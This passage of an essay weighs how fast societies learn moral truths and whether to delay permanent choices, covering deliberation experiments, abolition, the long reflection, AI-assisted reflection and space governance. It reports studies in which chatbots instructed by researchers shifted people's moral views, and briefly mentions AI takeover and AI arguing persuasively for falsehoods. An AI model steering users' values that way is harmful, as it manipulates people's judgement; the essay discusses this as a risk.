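Members of the public can change their views much faster than philosophers seem to, at least temporarily. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on "America in One Room", an experiment that brought 526 randomly selected American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. All but three completed it. The voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, using briefing papers that argued for and against each proposal.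 They also questioned panels of opposing experts. Before and after the weekend, they privately rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without taking part.

Some changes were very large. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and the share who supported letting people stay if they had been brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. The control group's views hardly changed. The discussion seems to have mattered, because in earlier experiments of this kind, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

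The follow-up *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) scored respondents from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) by their answers on the 26 proposals that most divided the parties.

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
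| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Only a third of the overall change remained after ten months, and even that seems to disappear when the participants are compared with the control group. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups already differed before the weekend, and groups that start out different may react differently to an election year. The control group began about 0.33 points more conservative than the participants, a larger difference than the 0.27 points by which the weekend moved the participants.

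The weekend may have had a more lasting effect on how people took part in politics. A year later, 91% of participants and 86% of the control group planned to vote for one of the two main presidential candidates, and the participants favoured Joe Biden by a much wider margin. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely and became more confident that their opinions were worth hearing. People might keep learning about politics even after forgetting most of what they learned during the weekend.

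It is hard to tell how much of the original change was moral, because someone who becomes more willing to admit refugees may have changed her values or learned something about refugees. The two parties' average positions moved closer on 20 of the 26 proposals, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate, since the right answer on some proposals may be at one extreme. Fishkin and colleagues recommend the method as a way to find out what the public wants after thinking about an issue, and leave it to other theorists to argue that deliberation finds better answers.

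The fading matters to the designers even if every change was an improvement. A civilisation that held one great debate and launched its spacecraft decades later might launch with the opinions it had before the debate. To avoid this, it would have to keep deliberating until it committed, or record its conclusions in a form its successors would respect.

### Conversations with a persuasive machine

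Two experiments from 2026 produced changes in moral views that lasted at least two weeks. In both, the researchers chose the direction of the change in advance.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, the participants discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots, assigned at random. One argued from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones, which judge acts by their effect on overall well-being. The researchers measured deontological and utilitarian leanings separately. Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other about the same.

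After the conversations, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in their deontological leanings and just under 1.0 in their utilitarian ones. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.5 and 0.7. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell how much considering the dilemmas a second time would have changed people's views on its own. But because participants were randomly assigned, the chatbots probably caused the difference between the groups.

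Lyu and colleagues interpret the persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. That may be so, but if one of the two theories is correct, half the participants internalised arguments for the wrong one. A researcher who had tested only the other half could have reported rapid and durable moral learning.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. They instructed a chatbot to argue for leniency if a rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Among the 26 people with complete results in both directions, low ratings rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4, and high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.7 and 7.0. The participants found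 this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral topics.

The ratings may have changed because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, whatever happens in between. The control condition is a poor check on this because its scenarios began near the middle, at 5.4. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. If they are right, the experiment produced something that looks like moral convergence. The gap between ratings shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3, but the ratings had only moved towards the midpoint of the scale.

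### What the abolition of slavery shows

Over centuries, people's own arguments and experiences might change moral views more than a chatbot with instructions does. The abolition of slavery is the usual example. Slavery was legal in much of the world for thousands of years. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of its colonies. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil in 1888.

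Moral argument played some part in the abolition of slavery, since British campaigners collected mass petitions from people who stood to gain nothing. Historians dispute how much economic interests mattered. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery as its sugar colonies declined in importance, while Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave economy was still thriving when Parliament banned the trade. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, most successfully in Haiti. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, notes that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain.

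These explanations lead to different expectations about future moral learning. If argument was the main cause of abolition, more argument might correct other moral mistakes. If British power was the main cause, the spread of abolition mainly reflects Britain's strength, and a slaveholding empire with as large a navy might have spread the opposite view. People can come to sincerely believe what they first accepted under pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after the US government had pressed the church to end it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

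If victims' own resistance was essential to past moral progress, further progress may be harder. Forethought points out that many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens and people who do not yet exist can't do this, and neither could the designers' simple minds. Engineers could also design digital minds that never complain. On this account, a civilisation first corrects the wrongs whose victims can object, leaving the errors it is worst at noticing. This favours the slowing learning curve over the steady one.

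The dates of abolition are weaker evidence that moral change slows. They show very little change for thousands of years, a great deal within about a century, and then less as few slaveholding countries remained. Any count of countries that have passed a law must level off once nearly all have passed it. The long flat period at the start may matter more, because it fits neither curve. Someone in 1700 who projected the past rate of progress on slavery would have concluded that further waiting was useless.

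Moral views can also improve on one question while getting worse on another. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. If those animals' suffering matters, the chance of committing to mistaken values may have risen during the century when most people came to see slavery as obviously wrong.

### How drift can look like progress

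People judge past values by present ones, so history will tend to look like gradual progress toward the truth even if values were only drifting. Forethought illustrates this with an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which everyone on a beach at sunset sees a line of reflected light on the water pointing straight at them.

They model reflection without any pull towards the truth as a random walk, in which a view takes small steps in random directions on a plane. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that a view starts 10 units from the truth and that its average squared distance from its starting point grows by one unit a year. After a century:

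- Its typical distance from where it started is √100, or 10 units.
- Its typical distance from the truth is √(100 + 100), or about 14 units, because steps in random directions lead away from any fixed target on average.

A historian at the end of the century who assumed her own view was correct would instead conclude that her society had started about 10 units from the truth and covered the whole distance.

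Agreement between separate societies would be better evidence, particularly if they had started from different views and had little influence on each other. There are few such cases in the modern world. Forethought says that many countries have moved towards liberal values as they have grown richer, but lists several explanations that have nothing to do with whether those values are true. Liberal societies may do better economically under present conditions, or countries may conform in order to trade and avoid war. The economic advantage could disappear if an advanced AI economy no longer needed human labour. Forethought also cites a study, which it had not checked, that finds Western countries and the rest of the world have grown further apart over the past 40 years on questions such as divorce and euthanasia.

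### Whether reflection converges at all

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power would, even under good conditions, come to share an accurate view of what is valuable and want to act on it. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With far better technology, someone who valued only pleasure might want to create beings that feel uniform bliss and have hardly any preferences, while someone who valued satisfied preferences would see little value in these beings.

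Present agreement may also reflect how little thinking people have done. People who start with similar views will still be close after a little reflection, but a slight difference in the direction their views are moving would put them far apart after much more. In the random-walk model, the typical distance between two people's views is √2 times the distance each has moved from the start. Both distances grow with the square root of time, so four centuries of reflection would leave people twice as far apart as one century would.

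If moral realism is true, there is at least something for everyone to converge on, and Forethought considers convergence more likely. But the right view might strike most people as alien. They might accept it and still not act on it, much as people agree that they should give more to charity and then don't. If moral beliefs do motivate people, some may prefer not to learn which view is right. On the learning curve, the error in people's beliefs could therefore fall steadily while e, the error in what they would commit to, stopped falling.

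If realism is false, Forethought sees little reason for different people to reach exactly the same moral views. To do so, even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had. They would also have to choose how to reflect, for instance how much weight to give an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory. Highly capable AI could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but these choices would remain.

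An anti-realist can accept all this and still use a learning curve if, as MacAskill suggests in *Better Futures* (2025), she takes the correct view to be what she would prefer after some ideal process of reflection. But the designers have to launch one set of spacecraft. If their views diverge, each designer may understand her own values better every year while the joint plan becomes less likely to match those values.

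Some readers of the essay replied that they would expect reflection to make them want other people to get what those people want, which would bring their aims closer together. Forethought answers that both parties will have changed enormously by then, and compares the hope to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. Forethought places more hope in bargains between groups that want different things. For example, one group could use the Milky Way for a comfortable version of ordinary life, while another uses all the other reachable galaxies to create as much happiness as possible. Threats or a concentration of power could prevent such a deal.

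A more radical anti-realist reply is that ideal reflection may have no single result even for one person. She would have to decide whom to talk to, which arguments to hear first and whether to alter her own mind, and small differences in these choices could lead to different values. The trolley and footbridge questions are a modest example, since their order alone changed some philosophers' answers. On this view a person partly chooses her values, and she still has to choose however long she reflects.

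If that is right, e has no fixed meaning for questions that only a choice can settle, and no learning rate applies to them. The designers could still learn facts by waiting, such as whether a piece of software has experiences. They could also find contradictions in their plans, or discover that they had misunderstood what they already cared about. After that, another century in danger would bring them no closer to an answer, because none would exist.

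## Proposals for a long reflection, by people or with AI

The designers can't measure how fast they are learning, and they may be learning slowly. Supporters of a long reflection would remove the danger of catastrophe first, so that slow learning would matter less.

### The proposed lengths

In a note in *The Precipice*, quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), Toby Ord suggests spending centuries or more before committing to one vision of the future, though he presents this figure as a guess. He hopes for a final answer about which future would be best, whether that is a moral truth or the view people would reach by an ideal process of reflection. If reason cannot settle some disputes, he would look for the best compromise between the remaining views, for example by dividing up the galaxies.

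*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects other proposed lengths. A research agenda by Hilary Greaves and colleagues at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute describes a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years, but leaves open whether it would be justified. In one interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he spoke of perhaps a million years. The researcher Wei Dai wrote of thousands or millions of years, according to a passage quoted by the economist Robin Hanson (2021) in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*.

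MacAskill supports his figure by comparing humanity to a person choosing a career. For a civilisation that may last billions of years, he says, tens of thousands of years are like a few minutes of a person's life. The comparison shows that a safe wait would use very little of the future, but not that finding the answer would take that long. In the earlier calculations, waits of this length were best only when learning slowed down and almost no hazard remained.

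In a reply to Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord says that reflection should ideally take thousands of years. He sets a separate upper limit of millions of years, because a longer delay would start to lose an appreciable share of the future.

The table shows how safe a civilisation would have to be for reflections of different lengths. The middle column uses the upper estimate of natural extinction risk given earlier, one in 870,000 a year.

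| Length of reflection | Total risk from natural causes | Yearly hazard that keeps total risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 0.03% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 10,000 years | 1.1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million years | 68% | 1 in 100 million |

Over a million years, cosmic expansion would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. The risk from asteroids and volcanoes could be a much stronger reason not to reflect for that long, even if people had eliminated every danger of their own making.

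### Safety first

Ord compares putting safety before reflection to putting out the current fires and building good fire defences before sitting down to think. The designers' calculations support this order if safety is achievable. With steady learning and a hazard of 0.1% a year, their best plan was to commit after 170 years, which was worth 0.77. If they could instead spend fifty years reducing the hazard to the natural level, they would have a 5% chance of dying in the attempt, but could then study for nearly eight hundred more years, and the plan would be worth 0.95.

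It would hardly matter if they learned nothing about values during those fifty years, because they could make up the time later in safety. Working on safety first would be better than the 170-year plan as long as the safety work took less than about 265 years.

Dai doubts that safety can come first. He thinks people are too flawed to be trusted with extremely powerful technology, however much time they have to think. Among other things, he says that they:

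- are bad at philosophy and don't realise it;
- use morality to compete for status;
- are easy to manipulate with flattery or with arguments that merely sound plausible.

A civilisation that had dealt with war and disease could still convince itself of a mistaken view and make it permanent, or stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence. According to this argument, humanity becomes secure only when it has largely finished correcting itself.

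In the terms used earlier, Dai is describing unchosen lock-in caused by the deliberation itself, so nobody can remove the risk before deliberation begins. Even a 0.1% annual risk of this kind shortened the best wait for an otherwise safe civilisation to between 170 and 270 years.

Ord accepts that eliminating every trap before reflecting is a simplification. He expects the traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He points to three thousand years of moral progress under much worse conditions, but no one in that time could make a mistake permanent across a galaxy.

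Lukas Gloor, a researcher MichaelA quotes, objects to the argument that humanity should concentrate on surviving because wiser descendants can decide what to do with the future. He argues that if careful and humble people end up in control, they will avoid most bad futures anyway. He thinks most future suffering is likely to come from events passing a point of no return before such people have control, and concentrating on survival helps least in those cases. A long reflection therefore requires someone to make sure it happens, as well as safety from extinction.

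### What a pause would have to control

*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum post with extracts and replies, presents Hanson's view that preventing irreversible change for centuries would require far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. He reasons that many small choices in a society move in the same direction and add up, after a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. To stop this, a global authority would have to supervise ordinary life so closely that it would amount to a world government.

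Ord answers that he and MacAskill would delay only radical steps, such as building a superintelligent AI or spreading across the galaxy, and that neither has proposed a ban on all new technology and choices. A commenter on the forum post similarly suggests allowing changes that are hard to reverse and forbidding only those that are impossible to reverse in principle. Another replies that this distinction depends on how much effort one allows for, because with enough effort people could reverse almost anything except extinction.

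The narrower ban would be much easier to enforce for some technologies than for others. One commenter doubts that any government could ban life extension for a thousand years while funding research on Alzheimer's disease. He thinks delay is more feasible for technology that is expensive to develop and has no clear benefit for the people paying for it. Sending spacecraft to other galaxies fits that description, but mining the solar system doesn't, because the owners could profit from it in their own lifetimes.

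Hanson also fears that the pause might never end. People would grow used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal, and if ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to end it. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future run by *brain emulations*, which are software copies of human brains. He apparently joined the forum discussion himself and said he would prefer that future, without any restrictions, to an eternal long reflection.

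On the impersonal view, an endless reflection would waste nearly everything, because nobody would ever settle the galaxies. But designers who could get only 0.77 by deliberating in danger should accept a 23% chance of endless reflection in return for immediate safety. That margin is wide, but Hanson could reasonably reply that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

### When safety requires a permanent choice

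Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, raises the objection mentioned at the start, that people may have to make permanent choices to become safe. The EA Forum entry on the subject concludes more broadly that it may be wrong to divide humanity's strategy into a safety stage followed by a reflection stage if safety measures also tend to close off moral options.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a numerical example of this trade-off. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also reduce diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. In this example, forming the government is a mistake because it lowers the future's expected value by 5% to avoid a 1% loss.

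The answer changes for a civilisation that plans to deliberate for a long time. If the hazard stays at 0.1% a year while the designers wait, the government's 5% loss is smaller than the cumulative risk they would otherwise run. The table compares their options, assuming steady learning, an initial error probability of 50%, and zero value for a reflection that never ends.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
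| Launch at once | 0.50 |
| Deliberate in danger for 170 years, then launch | 0.77 |
| Spend 50 years becoming safe, then deliberate | 0.95 |
| Become safe at once, with a 20% chance that reflection never ends | 0.80 |
| Form a world government at once, losing 5% of future value | 0.95 |
| The same government, if it also ends moral learning | 0.48 |

The option in the last row is slightly worse than launching at once. Safety is valuable here mainly because it gives the designers time to correct their values, and a government that kept everyone alive but suppressed dissent would prevent that. The option would still be better than deliberating in danger if study could eventually reduce the chance of error from 50% to about 19% or less.

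### Whether a pause would stop moral progress

A pause could slow moral learning even without an oppressive government. Stocker suggests that moral philosophy may have to take place in real situations rather than in a reflection cut off from them. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* argues that any step in a chain of reasoning may be wrong, so people need to try things and check the results. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of a hundred independent steps has about a 37% chance of being free of mistakes. The reader would let reflection and expansion happen together, and opposes delaying expansion for long in order to reflect.

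Societies do suffer for some mistaken beliefs through war, trade and migration. A country that misjudges its enemies may lose a war, and people may leave a country that is badly governed. If a long reflection ended these pressures, ideas might spread because they were pleasant to believe or raised their holders' status. But success in war or trade is weak evidence that a society's values are right. Slaveholding empires won many wars, and a society can grow rich by ignoring the suffering of animals.

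Ord wants the long reflection to continue the messy process of moral improvement through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion. He is wary of formal structures because they could make that process more likely to get stuck. Such a reflection could include many experiments on Earth but not experience of a settled galaxy, and some mistakes might become visible only after the galaxy is settled.

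One of Hanson's critics points out that people have lived in very static societies for most of history, so a pause might suit human nature better than he thinks. That history shows that societies can stay much the same for thousands of years, but it gives little reason to expect them to learn during a pause, since slavery survived those static periods.

### Reflection at the speed of machines

*For A Deep Reflection* accepts that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years and proposes using AI to do the thinking faster. It argues that once AI can automate intellectual work, AI might drive more progress in a few years than people could make in a thousand.

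The essay illustrates the stakes with two theories of population ethics. *Totalism* measures a population's value by adding up everyone's welfare. *Critical-level* views do the same, but first subtract a fixed threshold from each person's welfare. Suppose the threshold is one unit and a civilisation creates a trillion minds with half a unit of welfare each. Totalism counts this as a gain of 500 billion units, while the critical-level view counts it as a loss of 500 billion. A launch that followed the wrong theory could therefore be worse than no launch.

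The essay also argues that anyone who doesn't want more reflection before big decisions should probably want less, since the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. But a person can think that reflection improves decisions and still want less of it if every year of delay is dangerous. At a hazard of 1% a year, the designers did best not to wait at all, even though each year of study would have improved their values.

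The reader who wants to check reasoning against experience also objects that everybody might die during the reflection, and that AI lacks the creativity to speed it up. But if AI could speed it up, the first objection would be much weaker, because people would spend fewer years in danger.

### Whether AI also raises the hazard

The same technology could make those years more dangerous. Forethought expects AI that can replace human researchers to produce perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade, even if AI itself improves more slowly than it has so far. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and new ways of concentrating power among the challenges of such a period.

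If learning proceeds at a steady rate k, the yearly hazard is h, and we ignore galaxies lost to delay, the designers should stop deliberating when k × e/(1 − e) = h, where e is the chance of error. If AI multiplies both k and h by ten, they should stop at the same chance of error. They reach it in a tenth of the time but face ten times the yearly hazard, so the value of the plan is unchanged.

The next table assumes that AI raises k from 1% to 10% a year, and compares several possible hazards.

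| Yearly hazard with AI | Best wait | Chance of error at commitment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (unchanged) | 39 years | 1% | 0.95 |
| 0.5% | 24 years | 5% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 17 years | 9% | 0.77 |
| 2% | 11 years | 17% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 4 years | 33% | 0.54 |

Without AI, the best plan was worth 0.77 after 170 years. The designers gain from AI if it speeds up moral learning by a larger factor than it increases the danger. If AI did a thousand years' reflection in five, it would speed up learning 200-fold, and the designers would gain unless the hazard rose above 20% a year. Not all AI help need bring this danger. Ord meant the long reflection to come before superintelligence, with help from narrower and safer tools such as theorem provers.

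The 200-fold figure also assumes that AI speeds up every part of reflection. If people had to do a tenth of a thousand-year reflection themselves, at their own pace, it would take at least a century. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, they would have a 9.5% chance of dying before the end of that century. How much they must do themselves depends largely on whom they trust. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) thinks a responsible decision could take thousands of years if people insist on going through all the reasoning themselves instead of deferring to AI advisers, but only months if they don't.

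### Whether AI can judge moral questions

MacAskill has found AI very useful in his philosophical work. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he described using ChatGPT to formalise a theory of population ethics that required mathematics beyond his training. A mathematical argument can be checked line by line, but the designers would also need to know whether the theory was right. A model can be excellent at working out what a moral theory implies and still be unreliable at assessing whether to accept it.

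Persuasive arguments are not enough, because people in one of the chatbot experiments described earlier moved towards whichever theory their chatbot was told to defend. With enough computing power, designers could hear thousands of good arguments for each view and still be no better at choosing between them.

Many AI advisers may also add little independent evidence. In the two-view example, a lead of five independent signals, each right 60% of the time, justified 88% confidence. If five copies of one model always made the same mistakes, their agreement would justify only 60% confidence. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* attributes society's moral progress to many people with different blind spots correcting one another, and worries that a few prolific AI systems with little variety could dominate the discussion.

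MacAskill's *How to make the future better* lists related dangers, such as new ideas that spread because they are memorable rather than true, and AI that argues convincingly for falsehoods. He still thinks society is more likely to rely on AI too little than too much, because governments adopt new technology slowly and people may distrust it. He suggests an independent agency to rate models on how well they help users reason, and early work on data for evaluating conceptual reasoning. Such tests would matter a great deal to the designers because the previous table depends on a tenfold increase in correct moral learning, which might be very different from a tenfold increase in published arguments.

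In one of the interviews MichaelA quotes, MacAskill calls it reckless to tell obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it, even though he has some sympathy with moral realism. He would have AIs offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people made the judgements. People might gradually hand over more of the decisions, over a very long time.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses the word *viatopia* for a halfway stage from which a society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures. A society can seek low catastrophic risk, scientific knowledge and good ways of making decisions before it knows what it will finally want, just as lost travellers can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where to go.

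MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which means choosing an ideal society and aiming for it. He thinks utopianism has a terrible record, because later generations have usually found earlier utopias abhorrent. The opposite approach, solving the most urgent problems one at a time, gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. A government following it wouldn't know whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

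In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, in that a society commits to a way of deciding and leaves room for experiment instead of fixing the result. Committing to a procedure can still settle a great deal about the future, as it would if the procedure gave one ruler all the power. MacAskill expects any single ruler to have mistaken values, probably even after reflecting, so he favours distributing power widely.

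### A convention that can extend itself

No country is likely to agree now to a pause of several centuries. MacAskill suggests starting with one month, which the leading country in AI could plausibly adopt alone without losing its lead. At the end of the month, its leaders might see that they needed another, and later several more. Extending the pause this way is a benign version of what the government described earlier does when it uses ten years in power to secure the next twenty.

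Forethought sketches how a convention might work, though MacAskill says he does not plan to take this line of research further:

1. A panel of experts, guided by benchmarks, decides when an *intelligence explosion*, a period of dramatically faster progress in AI and other technology, is starting.
2. The United States, having promised to do so in advance, pauses its most advanced AI development for a month and calls a convention. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause too.
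3. The delegates draft treaties on new questions, such as the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space.
4. If they need longer, they extend the convention.

The delegates would have better AI advice than people have today and a clearer idea of what was coming, so they would deliberate when learning was fastest, provided they didn't start too late. MacAskill thinks the plan suits an explosion that unfolds over months or a few years. One that took only days would be over before the delegates arrived, and ordinary politics could probably handle a much slower one. A commenter adds that the experts might declare an explosion that never happens, or that everyone might wait for one while gradual dangers built up.

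Another objection is that the United States would soon be powerful enough to ignore any treaty it had signed. MacAskill replies that it might comply anyway, and that the treaties could include means of enforcement, such as requiring further AI development to be an international project.

Like the stopping rule in the two-view example, a series of extensions lets people respond to what they learn. But the pause could fail at each renewal. If each monthly renewal has a 99% chance of success, the pause has only about a 30% chance of lasting ten years. Longer terms would improve the odds by requiring fewer renewals. If the terms started at one month and doubled each time, ten terms would cover 85 years with nine renewals, and there would be a 91% chance that all nine succeed.

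The tenth of those terms would last almost 43 years. Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's essay, objects that a series of ever-longer constitutions looks like gradual lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. He also notes that, unlike a ruler in the entrenched government who wants power and will keep wanting it, people who are reflecting may change their minds about whether to continue, so there is less reason to expect each extension to lead to another. Another commenter, OscarD, warns that opponents of regulation may reject even a one-month pause if its supporters openly hope that it will grow.

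### Limits on settling space

Governments could also delay some permanent choices while going ahead with everything else. *How to make the future better* suggests that new space laws expire unless governments renew them. Limits on claiming resources could take effect only if an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Another proposal, which MacAskill credits to Ord, would require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes.

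Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, is a precedent for temporary agreements. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade other countries to join the United States. MacAskill acknowledges that groups might spend enormous resources competing for influence each time an agreement came up for renewal.

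The limits would have to cover the solar system as well as other stars. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow all the others and then ignore any rule about galaxies. Present law limits this only weakly. A 2015 US law lets American citizens and companies own what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. MacAskill says that governments do not seriously discuss large-scale expansion into space because they think it is far off.

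### Committing only part of the future

The launch example has so far let the designers commit only everything or nothing, which makes waiting look more dangerous than it needs to be. One commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* points out that if most disasters are local, keeping everyone in one place to reflect could increase the risk. A few settlements elsewhere might remove much of that risk while leaving most of the galaxies for later.

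Suppose the designers settle 1% of what they can reach now, using their present values, which have a 50% chance of being right. Suppose also that these settlements would survive a disaster on Earth and that having them halves the hazard to everyone else's deliberation, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year. With steady learning, the best wait for the remaining 99% rises from 170 years to 235. The value of the whole plan then has two parts:

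- The 1% settled now is worth 0.01 × 0.50, or 0.005.
- The 99% settled later is worth 0.99 × 0.847, or 0.838.

Together they are worth 0.84, compared with 0.77 for waiting with no settlements. The designers could give up to 23% of the galaxies away like this and still do better than by keeping everything open.

The calculation works only if the early settlers stay within their 1%. If they kept expanding, the designers would still end up making the whole commitment, just more slowly. An AI with fixed instructions might enforce the boundary, but those instructions would also be permanent, so a mistake in them would be as hard to correct as any other.

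Spacecraft that wait for further instructions, like the ones described at the start, would be another partial step. They could stop a rival from claiming distant galaxies while leaving open what to do there, although whoever seized the transmitter would then control them all. Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* recommends moving forward a little, seeing what happens and deliberating again, without pursuing any single set of values to the limit. They would begin with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. This lowers the damage from a mistake, which shortened the best wait in the earlier models.

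### Working on reflection or on safety

People who want to improve the future must also decide whether to work on bringing about a good reflection or on preventing extinction. Jordan Arel's *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* (2025) compares the two in a draft model. Arel uses "optimal reflection" to mean the best feasible process for considering everything that could greatly change the value of the future, and uses AI safety work to represent extinction prevention.

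His preliminary result is that extra work on reflection could plausibly be five times as valuable as extra work on AI safety. He released the summary for review only and says he does not currently endorse any of its conclusions.

According to Arel, work on avoiding extinction and work on reflecting well are equally valuable if humanity has a 44% chance of avoiding extinction and a 33% chance of reflecting well, a successful reflection makes the future ten times as good, progress is equally easy on both problems, and reflection doesn't increase the risk of extinction.

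A simple formula reproduces these figures. Let S be the chance of survival, R the chance of a successful reflection if humanity survives, and V the value of a future with reflection, where a future without it is worth 1. The expected value of the future is S × (1 + R × (V − 1)). It rises in two ways:

- One more percentage point of R adds 0.01 × S × (V − 1), or 0.0396 in Arel's case.
- One more percentage point of S adds 0.01 × (1 + R × (V − 1)), or 0.0397.

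As V becomes very large, the gains from work on reflection and from work on survival both grow, and the first approaches S/R, or 4/3, times the second. Therefore, even if reflection made the future infinitely better, work on it would be only a third more valuable than work on survival, because people have to survive in order to reflect. Arel finds this result surprising.

A smaller V changes the comparison much more. In the examples where the designers start with a 50% chance of error, a launch today is worth half as much as a perfect one, so V is 2. A percentage point of survival then adds three times as much value as a percentage point of reflection, so work on reflection would be equally worthwhile only if progress on it were three times as easy.

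Arel very roughly estimates that 1,200 people work on AI safety and at most 100 on reflection. He thinks many simple and useful projects may therefore remain undone, such as founding an organisation for reflection. But a field can also be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. Arel himself says that there are far fewer concrete proposals to offer governments on reflection than on AI safety, and he expects that persuading decision-makers may be the hardest part.

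His condition that reflection must not increase the risk of extinction is also hard to meet if reflection takes a long time. If committing at once would remove a hazard of 0.1% a year, a century of reflection would reduce S from 44% to about 40%. With V at 10, R would have to rise from 33% to about 38% to make up for the loss.
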